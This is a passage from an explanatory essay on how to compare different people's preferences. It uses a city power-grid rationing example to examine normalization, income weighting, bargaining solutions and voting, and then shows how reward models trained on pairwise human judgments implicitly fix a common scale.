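| How the city counts | Total for the exemption | Total against | Patients | Monsters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
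| Adds the true stakes | 5,000 | 95 | Win | Win |
| Adds the square roots of the stakes | 158 | 95 | Win | Win |
| Caps each person's stake at 10 | 50 | 95 | Lose | Lose |
| Equalises range or variance over the two options | 5 | 95 | Lose | Lose |
| Equalises range, then multiplies by 20 for medical need | 100 for patients, 5 for monsters | 95 | Win | Lose |

The first four methods use only the strength of people's preferences, which is the same for the patients and the monsters. If a method of this kind gives the monsters' preferences too little weight to prevail, it must do the same to the patients' preferences.

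The last method separates them because it also uses their reasons for wanting the electricity. Somebody has to decide to count medical need but not pleasure in a well-lit garden, and somebody has to choose the number 20. With 15, the patients would lose by 75 to 95.

Broad normalization gives people more influence over the decisions they care about most, so it seems able to help the patients without using any medical information. Suppose the exemption is one of 100 equally likely yes-or-no decisions. A neighbour has 1 unit at stake in each, while a patient has 1,000 units at stake in the exemption and 1 in each of the others.

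The average squared stake is 1 for the neighbour and about 10,000 for the patient. The city has to divide the patient's scores by about 100, the square root of 10,000, to equalise their average variances. She then has about ten times as much influence as a neighbour over the exemption, and a hundredth as much over everything else. The patients still lose, 50 to 95. If the exemption were one of 400 decisions, each patient would have about 20 times a neighbour's influence over it, and the patients would win 100 to 95.

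Equalising the average range would help the patients more than equalising variance, because variance is more sensitive to a single huge stake. With 100 decisions, equalising the average range would make each patient count about 91 times as much as a neighbour on the exemption, and the patients would win by about 455 to 95.

Either measure helps the patients because they care about one decision far more than the rest. It gives the same help to a monster that craves only electricity. But if an illness made all 100 decisions a matter of survival for someone, with 1,000 at stake in each, normalization would divide her scores by 1,000 and she would count the same as a neighbour.

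### Choices that are worse on every theory

The example of the two districts, where narrow normalization left both residents and businesses worse off, adapts one that Gustafsson gives about moral theories. A woman has 50% credence in each of two theories. She knows that a new paper will soon raise her credence in one of them to 60%, but not which one. She will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 on the theory that the paper supports and 1 on the other, and a safe option worth 4 on both.

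As in the districts, normalizing over the two options turns every score into 0 or 1. The bold option then wins by 0.6 to 0.4 whichever theory the paper supports, so she knows in advance that she will choose it.

Suppose theory 1 is true. Given her credences, the paper has a 60% chance of supporting theory 1, because the evidence is more likely to favour the true theory. The expected value of being bold is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while the safe option would have given her 4. The calculation for theory 2 is the same. By normalizing, she follows a plan that she knows is worse in expectation whichever theory is true. This happens whenever the paper shifts her credence by less than 25 percentage points. Range and variance normalization both lead to this result.

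It may seem odd that the paper's conclusion affects which options she has, but Gustafsson has another version in which a coin toss decides that. The safe option is worth 6 on both theories, and the bold option is worth 7 on whichever theory the coin picks and 1 on the other. If she normalizes, she chooses the bold option only when it is worth 7 on the theory that the paper supported. If the paper again shifts her credence by ten points, she can expect 5.3 on either theory, less than the 6 she would get by always choosing the safe option.

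She could avoid the problem by choosing a plan before she reads the paper and sticking to it. Gustafsson replies that she would then be ignoring moral evidence, and that there is no reason to give special authority to the moment when she made the plan. She could instead normalize over all the plans available at the start, which would lead her to play safe. But then what she ought to do now would depend on options she no longer has, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

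These replies are less convincing when applied to a city. A city that chooses one scale for all its districts in advance isn't ignoring evidence about whose preferences are correct, because moving from one district to the next provides none. The moment the city adopts its rules also has a natural authority that an arbitrary moment in one person's life lacks. And residents in the north may have good reason to care what happens in the south, if a concession in one district is made in exchange for a gain in the other.

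Gustafsson shows that adding up values at a constant exchange rate always avoids plans that are worse on every theory, even if the rate is arbitrary. Narrow normalization goes wrong because it recalculates the rate for each decision. Any constant rate would fix this, so the city can't use consistency to choose among them.

### Constructing an exchange rate

Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, says we need to explain what makes a comparison between theories of value true. Riedener has defended a constructivist answer, on which these comparisons result from a person's ideal deliberation about what she ought to do given her uncertainty, and don't exist independently of her. Suppose she has equal credence in two theories and concludes, after deliberating well, that a gain of 3 on one exactly makes up for a loss of 1 on the other. Then three units of the first theory are worth one unit of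 the second. She could have deliberated badly, but there is no fact about the exchange rate beyond what she would conclude by deliberating ideally.

Riedener uses a version of Harsanyi's theorem to derive the exchange rate from judgments like this. Gustafsson objects that many sets of judgments meet the theorem's conditions, and that choosing between them seems arbitrary. Also, as with the grid controller, the theorem can be applied only once the judgments are made, but she wanted the exchange rate to help her make them.

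A city also has to decide who deliberates. If the 100 people in the ventilator case vote and each follows their own interest, the patients lose by 95 to 5. If a planner deliberates for them, she sets the exchange rate, and she might judge one patient's loss to be as bad as the inconvenience of 30 neighbours. The exemption would then win by 150 to 95. On a constructivist view her comparison could be sound, but the neighbours could fairly ask why her deliberation should bind them.

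### Goods that theories have in common

Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, bases exchange rates on what the theories themselves say is valuable. In one of the paper's examples, Clara is sure that pleasure is valuable in itself but unsure about beauty. On one theory only pleasure counts, and on the other beauty counts too. Tarsney calls a unit of pleasure a hedon. An aestheton is the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on the theory that values both. If Clara's credence in the pleasure-only theory is p, the expected value of an option is

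hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons

If p is 60%, a gallery visit that gives her 7 hedons and 6 aesthetons is worth 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 9.4, so a film that gives her 10 hedons is better. The calculation doesn't use the range or variance of either theory, so adding a terrible option can't change which of the two is better.

The method assumes that a hedon is worth the same on both theories, but Tarsney accepts that this can fail. For example, Clara might think the pleasure-only theory is true only if value exists independently of human attitudes, and the other theory only if value depends on them. She would then have no obvious reason to think that pleasure matters equally on both.

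Sometimes the theories' content gives only a rough comparison. Simone is torn between utilitarianism and a theory that gives people below some threshold of well-being twice the weight of people above it. That theory might count badly off people for more than utilitarianism does, or better-off people for less. Its rationale may settle which. If the rationale is that deprivation is bad beyond the suffering it causes, for instance, badly off people count for more. If the theory has no such rationale, Tarsney suggests letting the weight of badly off people lie anywhere between 1, the weight utilitarianism gives everyone, and 2, with better-off people at half that weight.

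Suppose Simone has equal credence in both theories and can either give 10 units of well-being to someone below the threshold or 13 to someone above it. Utilitarianism favours the better-off person by 3, and the other theory favours the badly off person by 3.5 to 7, so she should help the badly off person. If she could give the better-off person 14 units, the right choice would depend on the exact weight.

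Tarsney concedes that groups of theories with enough in common may be "few, small, and far between". Where theories have too little in common, Simone might have to use another method, such as following the group of theories she finds most plausible.

For people, the equivalent would be a good that everyone values, such as free time or evening electricity. Clara's theories are both hypotheses about the value of the same pleasure, and she may have no reason to think they disagree about it, but two people who both value electricity can value it very differently. A planner who treats electricity as worth the same to everyone assumes the comparison she set out to find.

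The result can also depend on which good is assumed to be worth the same to everyone. Suppose each neighbour would give up six minutes of free time for the electricity at stake, and each patient would give up 40 hours. If an hour of free time is worth the same to everyone, the exemption wins by 200 hours to 9.5. If the electricity is worth the same to everyone, the exemption loses by 95 to 5.

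## Money, poverty lines and fallback points as the common measure

Economists usually use money as the common good, rather than free time or electricity. They ask how much each person would pay to get one option instead of another, which they call her willingness to pay, and add up the answers.

Suppose each resident on the grid would pay €20 a month to have rule A instead of rule B, and each business would pay €60 a month to have B instead of A. If their other gains are proportional to their scores, a business's point is worth three times a resident's, so k is 3 and rule B wins.

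Money avoids one weakness of the zero-one rule, because adding a hopeless option to the list doesn't change what anyone would pay to have A instead of B. It can also reflect real differences in how much people want something. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) gives the example of an item that one person values at $100 and another at $50. Giving it to the first person seems reasonable, but their claims are equal on the zero-one scale.

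Rich people will pay more for the same benefit, so the businesses' €60 might mean that power cuts hurt them three times as much, or that their owners have three times as much money.

The usual defence of adding up money is that the winners could compensate the losers. Under rule B, each business could pay a resident €30 and both would be better off than under A. But Peitler and Schlag point out that if nobody makes the payments, adding up money is a judgment about whose gains matter more. In their example of student prices, adults would have to pay between $7,500 and $18,750 for a single price to benefit both groups, and such transfers rarely happen.

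They also show that measuring everyone's gains in some other good instead of money can reverse the result, as it did with free time and electricity.

### Weighting money by income

The standard correction is to multiply each person's gains and losses by a distributional weight, which is higher for people with lower incomes. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British finance ministry's guide to appraising public spending, uses the formula

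weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

after adjusting incomes for household size. The exponent measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. With an exponent of 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra pound to them. With a higher exponent, the value falls faster.

On the grid, suppose residents' median income is half the national median and business owners' is one and a half times the national median.

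| Exponent | Residents' weight | Businesses' weight | k | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | C |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.59 | 0.72 | A |
| 1.6 | 3.03 | 0.52 | 0.52 | A |

The British government uses two of these exponents. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, on weighing future benefits against present ones, sets the exponent at 1.0, although it also lists estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. A city would choose rule C if it took its exponent from one document and rule A if it used the other.

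*Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland, 2025) reports that recent estimates range from 1.2 to 2.0. At 1.6, the midpoint, a dollar counts about 2.5 times as much for an American household at the 25th percentile of income as for one at the median, and about half as much for a household at the 75th percentile.

Economists get these estimates from choices such as how much insurance people buy and how much they save. Those choices show how someone weighs a dollar when she is poor against a dollar when she is rich. Using the estimates to compare two people also requires assuming that everyone with the same income gets the same benefit from an extra dollar. The evidence on insurance can't establish this, for the reason Robbins gave in 1932.

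Very poor people would get enormous weights under the formula, so Acland limits the weights to between 0.2 and 5. Without limits, critics could complain of a "tyranny of the poor", in which nobody else's costs and benefits matter. Acland calls the limits arbitrary and says they sometimes noticeably change the result, but thinks it is more important that analysts agree on some limits so their studies are comparable.

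Income weights also miss needs unrelated to income. Suppose a woman who needs a ventilator to stay alive would pay €200, all she can spare, to be exempt from power cuts. Even with the maximum weight of 5, her exemption counts for €1,000. If 95 neighbours on median incomes would each pay €11 to avoid slightly longer cuts, their total of €1,045 outweighs it.

Whether to use weights at all is politically disputed. The Biden administration included them in its guidance for American regulators, and the Trump administration rescinded that guidance in 2025. The British guide requires analysts who use weights to show the unweighted figures as well. Under that rule, the city would have to publish one column on the grid in which B wins and another in which A wins, and readers could see that adjusting for income had changed the result.

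### Making an extra euro count equally at the poverty line

People with the same income can differ in how much they dislike risk, so their von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities can have different shapes. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, keep these differences and propose a common unit. An extra euro should count the same for everyone who is living exactly on the poverty line. If u is a person's utility from income and z is the poverty line, her rescaled utility from income x is

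u(x) / u′(z)

where u′(z) is her marginal utility at the line, meaning how fast her utility rises with income there.

Suppose the poverty line is €1,000 a month. Ann lives on €810 and is cautious, so her utility is the square root of her income. Ben lives on €1,200 and doesn't mind risk, so his utility equals his income. The city has a few euros to give to one of them.

| Scale | Extra euro for Ann | Extra euro for Ben | Who gets the money |
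|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at no income, 1 at the poverty line | 0.00056 | 0.00100 | Ben |
| An extra euro at the poverty line counts as 1 | 1.11 | 1.00 | Ann |

The scale in the first row is a version of the zero-one rule proposed by the legal scholar Matthew Adler. It favours Ben, who isn't poor, over Ann, who is. Because Ann is cautious, the first few hundred euros take up most of her scale, leaving little for income just below the poverty line.

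Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that, if nobody likes risk, their scale is the only one that meets Harsanyi's conditions and a modest principle of fairness. The principle is that moving money from someone above the poverty line to someone below it never makes things worse, as long as neither reaches the line. To see why, suppose an extra euro at the line counted for less when Ann got it than when Ben did. If Ann were just below the line and Ben just above it, moving a euro from Ben to Ann would lower the total and so violate the principle.

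Under a stronger principle, a transfer from any richer person to any poorer one would count as an improvement. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that no ranking can satisfy this principle along with Harsanyi's conditions when people's attitudes to risk differ.

The choice of scale can greatly change how a fixed sum is divided. With zero-one scaling, there are always some preferences for which the best division gives nearly all the money to one person. With the poverty-line unit, the best division brings everyone up to the line before anyone goes above it.

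However, someone has to set the poverty line. If the city sets it at €700, an extra euro counts as 0.93 for Ann and 1 for Ben, so Ben gets the money. Fleurbaey and Zuber accept that the line in their first argument is arbitrary. Their second argument ties it to the income at which adding another person to the population makes society neither better nor worse. That gives the line a meaning, but people who can't agree about power cuts are unlikely to agree on what that income is.

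To apply the method to the grid, the city would also have to convert each rule into income, for example by asking how much extra money would compensate a resident for having B instead of A. A ventilator user with €1,200 a month would count as above the poverty line unless the city first deducted something for her illness, and setting the size of that deduction would require another comparison between people.

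### Bargaining from a fallback point

Bargaining theory measures gains from the fallback point, which is what each party gets if there is no agreement. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the outcome with the largest product of gains:

(residents' score − residents' fallback) × (businesses' score − businesses' fallback)

Among outcomes that leave nobody below their fallback, the Nash solution is the one with the highest product of everyone's gains over their fallbacks. Doubling the businesses' scores also doubles their fallback, so every product doubles and the same outcome still ranks first. Adding a constant to their scores raises their fallback by the same amount, so their gains don't change. The Nash solution therefore doesn't depend on anyone's units and appears to need no comparison between people.

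The Nash solution still compares the two sides' gains. At the solution, a small change that increases one side's gain by 2% cuts the other side's gain by at least 2%. The method treats equal percentage gains as equally important, which is the unit of comparison that Caradonna and Raines found in it.

Percentages depend on the starting point. Suppose the city can choose among the three rules by lottery, and both groups have a fallback of 0, as bad as their worst rule. Among the lotteries that can't be changed to help one group without hurting the other, those that most favor residents mix A with C. If residents get x from such a mix, businesses get (90/85) × (100 − x), so the product of the two groups' gains is largest when x is 50. The city then uses A with 41% probability and C with 59%, which gives residents 50 and businesses about 53.

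Now suppose the businesses own generators, which give them a fallback of 40. Everyone's opinions of A, B and C stay the same, but the product is now x × (businesses' score − 40), which is largest when residents get about 31 and businesses about 73. The chance of rule A falls to 19%, and residents lose 19 points because businesses could cope better without a deal.

A bad fallback hurts in the same way. The worse it would be for a group if no agreement were reached, the less bargaining power the group has, however much it needs the electricity. Suppose residents would suffer far more without an agreement than under any of the three rules, so that their fallback is −200. Going from B to C would then raise their gain from 200 to 215, or 7.5%, while cutting the businesses' gain by 10%. The Nash solution would therefore be rule B, the worst of the three for residents.

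Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed the main rival in 1975. They measure each side's gain as a share of the largest gain it could get without pushing the other below its fallback. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the best outcome that gives both sides the same share. Peitler and Schlag also divide each side's gain by its largest possible gain, but they add up the shares instead of making them equal, which turns relative utilitarianism into a bargaining rule.

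| Fallbacks (residents, businesses) | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Relative utilitarian bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50, 53 | 51, 51 | 15, 90 (rule C) |
| 0, 40 | 31, 73 | 33, 71 | 15, 90 (rule C) |
| −200, 0 | 0, 100 (rule B) | 28, 76 | 0, 100 (rule B) |

(Each cell gives the residents' score first.)

The first two methods give similar results in the top rows, but they can differ more in other cases. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, looks for the cases where they differ most. On a scale from 0 at the fallback to 1 at each side's best outcome, the gap is largest when one side can have everything it wants while the other still gets half. Nash gives them 1 and 0.5, and Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each of them two-thirds. Steinerberger thinks that Nash perhaps gives too much weight to the stronger side's advantage and that Kalai-Smorodinsky ignores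 it, and cites an experiment in which people preferred an outcome closer to Kalai-Smorodinsky's.

Adding up the shares can produce a much more lopsided result. Suppose one outcome gives the first side everything it wants and the second side 1%, another gives the second side everything and the first side nothing, and the only other options are mixtures of the two. The shares add up to 1.01 in the first outcome and 1 in the second, so maximizing the sum selects the first. Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky would both give each side about half. Steinerberger calls this a very slight utility monster. The top row of the table is a milder example, in which residents get 15 instead of about 50 because C's total is 5% higher.

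Rule D on the engineer's list, which scores −100 for businesses, doesn't affect any of the three methods because businesses would rather have no deal. The engineer can therefore no longer change the weights by adding terrible options, but she can still change them by defining what "no deal" means. If the city keeps its current rule until both sides agree to replace it, and that rule is B, businesses have a fallback of 100 and will accept nothing else, so all three methods keep B. If the current rule is A, all three keep A.

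### Whether a lottery can be better than every rule in it

Peitler argues that neither Nash nor Kalai-Smorodinsky is rational. Suppose an arbitrator must give one indivisible item to one of two people. Both methods rank tossing a coin above giving the item to either person directly. Under the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, however, a coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, so it can't be better than both.

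Peitler turns this into an axiom requiring that an outcome that is best when lotteries aren't allowed still be among the best when they are. A second axiom says that if two outcomes are both best, so is any lottery between them. Only relative utilitarian bargaining satisfies both axioms and four standard conditions, which include efficiency, equal treatment of people in symmetrical positions and independence from the units of utility.

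Many people think a coin toss is fair because it gives both sides a chance, but Peitler replies that they may be thinking of other benefits, such as protection against a biased arbitrator or the comfort of losing a public draw instead of being passed over. To set these aside, Peitler imagines an unbiased arbitrator, people who care only about who gets the item, and a randomizing device that might destroy it. An arbitrator following the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would use the device even if it had a 99% chance of destroying the item, because handing the item to one person gives the other no gain. An arbitrator following relative utilitarian bargaining wouldn't accept any risk of destroying it.

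This objection is strong when only one person can get the item. It is weaker for the grid, where shortages recur and the city could use rule A on 41% of evenings and rule C on the rest. If people care about each evening separately, residents would actually receive about 50 and businesses about 53. Preferring this schedule to both A and C would still break Harsanyi's conditions, but a city would hardly be irrational to want both groups to get something.

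Peitler also describes a version of relative utilitarian bargaining that multiplies each side's share by a weight for its bargaining power. When the fallbacks are 0, the businesses' weight divided by the residents' has the same effect as k, so changing this ratio can put any of the three rules first.

### One person, one vote

Voting seems to avoid all this, since nobody has to report a utility or a fallback. Suppose the city has 51 residents and 49 businesses. The residents prefer A to both B and C, so A beats each of them 51 to 49 in a head-to-head vote.

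If the city adds up their original scores instead, C wins with 5,175 points, against 5,100 for A. A wins the vote because voting counts a resident's loss of 85 points from having C instead of A as equal to a business's loss of 90 from having A instead of C. As in the kindergarten example, majority voting also puts preferences on a common scale, by giving every preference between two options the same strength.

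There are good reasons to discard intensity. Nobody can gain votes by exaggerating, and a rich person's vote counts no more than a poor person's. These reasons support a decision about what should count, but they don't show that the 51 residents have more at stake.

Ballots that collect more information require the same decision. Range voting gives everyone's preferences the same maximum strength. The Borda count, which training on human feedback resembles, gives points for an option's place in each person's ranking. If there are equal numbers of residents and businesses, and each person gives 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second, all three rules tie. C's five-point lead disappears because a ranking doesn't record that businesses like C almost as much as B.

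### Negotiating norms instead of adding up preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems serving many people shouldn't aim to maximize those people's combined preferences. They doubt that everyone's utilities fit on one scale. They also think that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent system would have an incentive to do so. Instead, they want the people affected by each kind of system to negotiate norms for it, much as self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road.

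Agreeing on which claims come first could settle some questions that the scales leave open. When the city multiplied patients' scores for medical need, their exemption from power cuts depended on whether it multiplied by 20 or 15. Residents and businesses could agree that no ventilator may lose power, without agreeing on a multiplier, as long as they accept that this claim comes before the others.

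The city would still have to divide the rest of the power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that for an agreement to be fair, it may be enough, as some theories of the social contract hold, that everyone benefits relative to an "originally fair bargaining position". The negotiators would then have to decide how much the businesses' advantage from owning generators should count. If they accept a starting position that includes the generators as fair, the Nash solution gives residents 31, compared with 50 if they disregard the generators.

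Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a more demanding condition, that a norm must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Residents could object to C because they score 85 points lower under it than under A, and businesses could object to A because they score 90 points lower under it than under C. Deciding which objection is reasonable seems to require comparing the two losses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't rule out such comparisons. They agree, for example, that one person's severe illness should count for more than another's inconvenience from wearing a mask, but say that justifying this requires a moral argument that utility theory can't provide.

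They also consider what to do if people can't agree. Each party could run its own AI system where this does little harm to others, but the city has only one grid. Alternatively, a system could follow the norms people *would* agree to. Somebody would then have to work out those norms, which requires assuming a fallback for each side.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on norms should be much easier than agreeing on a scale for ranking every consequence, and that adding up preferences lets a small group choose everyone's weights. This is a good reason to negotiate whatever people can settle without a scale. For the rest, people must still decide how much weight each side gets in the negotiation. For example, if residents share one seat and businesses share another, 60 residents have the same say as 40 businesses, but if each person gets a seat and the majority decides, the residents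 can decide everything.

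## How training on pairwise judgments sets the scale

Developers who train language models on human feedback rarely choose a common scale. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model on their choices. The training sets a scale anyway, because it estimates how strongly people prefer an answer from how consistently they choose it.

### Fitting a reward model

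A reward model gives each answer a score, r. To connect scores with choices, developers usually use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(someone prefers y to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two answers have the same score, people choose each half the time. They choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 4. Economists call this the logit model of choice, as Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

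Training starts from arbitrary scores. For each judgment, the computer works out the probability that the formula gave to the answer the person actually chose, and takes minus its logarithm. Adding these up gives the loss:

loss = sum over all judgments of log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

The computer then repeatedly adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. When y's score is 3 higher than z's, a judgment for y adds 0.05 to the loss and a judgment for z adds 3.05, so a few judgments for z are enough to narrow the gap. If 73 out of 100 people choose y, the loss is smallest when y's score is about 1 higher than z's, because the formula then gives y a 73% chance of being chosen.

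Finally, developers train the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it behaved before. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the judgments, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Rawat points out that DPO combines people's preferences in the same way, because it uses the same formula with an implicit score.

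### Noise becomes the unit

The Bradley-Terry formula treats all the judgments as if they came from one person. Suppose instead that each person has her own utilities, u, and her own level of noise, q, and chooses y over z with probability

σ((u(y) − u(z)) / q)

If we double both the utilities u and the noise q, every choice probability stays the same. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes this point about noise that varies between prompts, and the algebra is the same when the noise varies between people. We can therefore use choices to estimate only the size of a utility gap relative to the noise. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every gap. Someone who used to choose the better answer 90% of the time then chooses it 75% of the time.

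The usual formula has no q, which amounts to setting q to 1 for everyone. One unit of utility is then the gap at which a person chooses her preferred answer 73% of the time.

Suppose a wrong answer about the dose of a medicine would harm Ann and Ben equally. Ann reads carefully and picks the accurate answer 95% of the time. Ben picks it only 70% of the time because he is tired at the end of a long shift. The utility gap between the two answers that fits their choices is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for Ann and log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for Ben. Ben's tiredness therefore makes Ann's preference count as roughly 3.5 times as strong as his.

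People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so consistency is some evidence of strong preferences, but consistency also depends on how easy the difference is to see. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected answer in both cases, so the formula treats the two corrections as equally important.

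*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that, in DPO, less noise in people's choices implies that the language model responds more sharply to differences in their preferences, if the penalty for drifting from the reference model is held fixed.

### When strong preferences stop registering

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer y and 40% prefer answer z. If nobody makes mistakes, y gets 60% of the judgments no matter how strongly anyone feels.

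Now suppose people do make mistakes. The 60% prefer y by only 0.5 units, so they choose it 62% of the time. The 40% prefer z by 4 units, so they choose y only 2% of the time. The share of judgments that favour y is

0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.38

so z wins. The sum of utilities also favours z, since 0.4 × 4 is more than 0.6 × 0.5. The mistakes helped, because they revealed that the majority barely cared.

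But if the 60% prefer y by 2 units, they choose it 88% of the time, and y wins 54% of all comparisons. The sum of utilities still favours z, by 1.6 to 1.2. The minority's preference is twice as strong as the majority's, but the minority already chooses z 98% of the time, so the extra strength can add very few choices for z.

| Strength of preference | Chance of choosing the preferred answer | Votes beyond an even split, per 100 people | Extra votes per unit of strength |
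|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 12.2 | 24.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88% | 38.1 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 98% | 48.2 | 12.1 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 50.0 | 6.2 |

Weak preferences count roughly in proportion to their strength, as they would in a sum, while strong ones count much like votes in a majority vote, capped at one per person. If the 40% preferred z by a million units, y would still win with 53%. Whenever a 60% majority prefers y by more than about 1.6 units, the minority can't change the result, however strong its preferences. The cap keeps a utility monster from dictating the result, but it also limits the influence of a patient whose life depends on the answer.

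A developer who sees only the judgments can't tell that anything has gone wrong, because y would also win 54% of the time if everyone preferred it by 0.14 units, and in that case the sum of utilities would favour y. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this problem arises whenever the curve linking utility gaps to choices isn't a straight line.

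Later training can magnify the error. Halpern and colleagues' formula for the ideal result multiplies the language model's original probability of giving an answer by e^(b·r), where r is the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number b sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the model originally gave y and z equally often and b is 10, scoring y 0.14 higher than z makes the model give y 80% of the time.

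People can also gain influence without lying about which answer they prefer. When the 60% preferred y by only 0.5 units, y got 38% of the judgments. If they had taken more care and always chosen y, y would have gotten 61% and won.

### Borda scores and majority labels

With more than two answers, a single set of scores has to fit many comparisons. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random competing answer. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by their Borda scores if there is unlimited data and each answer can have any score. They credit the closest earlier version to Anderson and colleagues in 2009 and trace the main step to Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

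The proof looks at what happens when the loss is as small as possible. Raising or lowering y's score slightly then makes no difference to the loss, which is true only if the formula's predictions for y are right on average:

actual average win rate of y = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the competing answers z

The left side is y's Borda score. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward.

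Suppose the city asks residents and businesses to compare power grid rules A, B and C in pairs. The table gives each rule's average win rate against the other two. In the second row, everyone chooses the better of two rules 73% of the time when the rules are 20 points apart.

| How people choose | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes mistakes | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | Tie |
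| Both groups are equally noisy | 49.9% | 48.6% | 51.5% | C |
| Businesses are half as noisy as residents | 49.5% | 51.5% | 49.1% | B |
| Residents are half as noisy as businesses | 50.4% | 45.0% | 54.6% | C |

With equal noise, C wins because businesses often pick it over B by mistake, which reveals that they like C almost as much as B. If businesses become more careful, their unit doubles and B wins, as it did when someone doubled their scores directly. If residents become more careful, A still doesn't win, although doubling their weight in a sum would make it win. Residents already chose A over C 99% of the time, so their extra care mostly helps C against B.

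Borda scores also depend on which answers people compare. Suppose nobody makes mistakes and 60% of people prefer y to z, so y gets the higher reward. A developer then adds w, a slightly worse paraphrase of z. The 60% now rank the answers y, z, w, and the other 40% rank them z, w, y. y beats each of the others 60% of the time, but z beats y 40% of the time and w every time, an average of 70%. z therefore gets the highest reward, even though the only change was adding an answer that nobody ranks first.

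This is a practical problem because language models produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Someone then has to decide which answers count as close, much as someone had to assign weights to options in variance normalization.

Some developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. In the example, y wins two contests, z wins one and w wins none, so y comes first again. The paraphrase no longer helps z, but a pair that splits 51 to 49 now gets the same label as one that splits 99 to 1, so the developer loses what people's mistakes could have revealed about how strongly they feel.

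Training a real reward model can't set each answer's score independently, because a single formula scores them all. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues showing that such a formula can rank one answer above another even when every person prefers the second. Such a ranking violates the unanimity condition that Harsanyi used to justify adding utilities.

### The sign estimator

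In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) try to recover the ranking by average utility from ordinary pairwise judgments. They assume that everyone gives some reference option a utility of 0 and that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so utilities are already measured in units of that noise. They don't rescale each person's utilities to have equal range or variance.

They first show how standard fitting departs from the average. Suppose utilities are weighted sums of an answer's features, and the feature differences between paired answers follow a bell curve. Standard fitting then weights each person by the average variance of her choices. Someone who chooses an answer 62% of the time has a variance of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24 on that pair, while someone who chooses it 98% of the time has a variance of 0.02. The more decisive person therefore has much less weight per unit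 of utility, as the declining last column of the table of preference strengths suggests.

The proposed alternative, the sign estimator, changes the loss. Standard training penalizes a wrong prediction more when the scores are further apart. The sign estimator just finds the scores that put the chosen answer first in as many judgments as possible.

Aouad and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, training on pairwise judgments gives the same ranking as average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. When two answers, y and z, have the same average utility, symmetry means that for everyone who favours y by some amount, someone else favours z by the same amount, so the judgments split evenly. If y has the higher average, the majority favours y. Scores that agree with the majority on every pair therefore rank the answers by average utility.

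When utilities are weighted sums of features, the method finds the relative sizes of the average person's weights but not their overall scale, so Aouad and colleagues scale the weight vector to length 1. The error is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of judgments, so halving it takes about eight times as many judgments.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 43,834 pairs of answers and 200 simulated people, chosen from more than 2,500 that Toubia and colleagues had built from interviews with real Americans. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer each answer. Standard fitting ranked the two answers differently from average utility in 11.6% of pairs, compared with 8.2% for the sign estimator. The angle between the estimated weights and the true average weights was 63° with standard fitting and about 41° with the sign estimator. When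 Aouad and colleagues increased the differences between people, the gap between the two error rates widened, with standard fitting at 18.2% and the sign estimator at 11.2%.

The simulated people didn't meet the symmetry condition, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from it. But the "true" average came from utilities that Aouad and colleagues had inferred from choice probabilities. The test therefore shows that the sign estimator is better at averaging utilities in noise units, but not whether a noise unit means the same for everyone.

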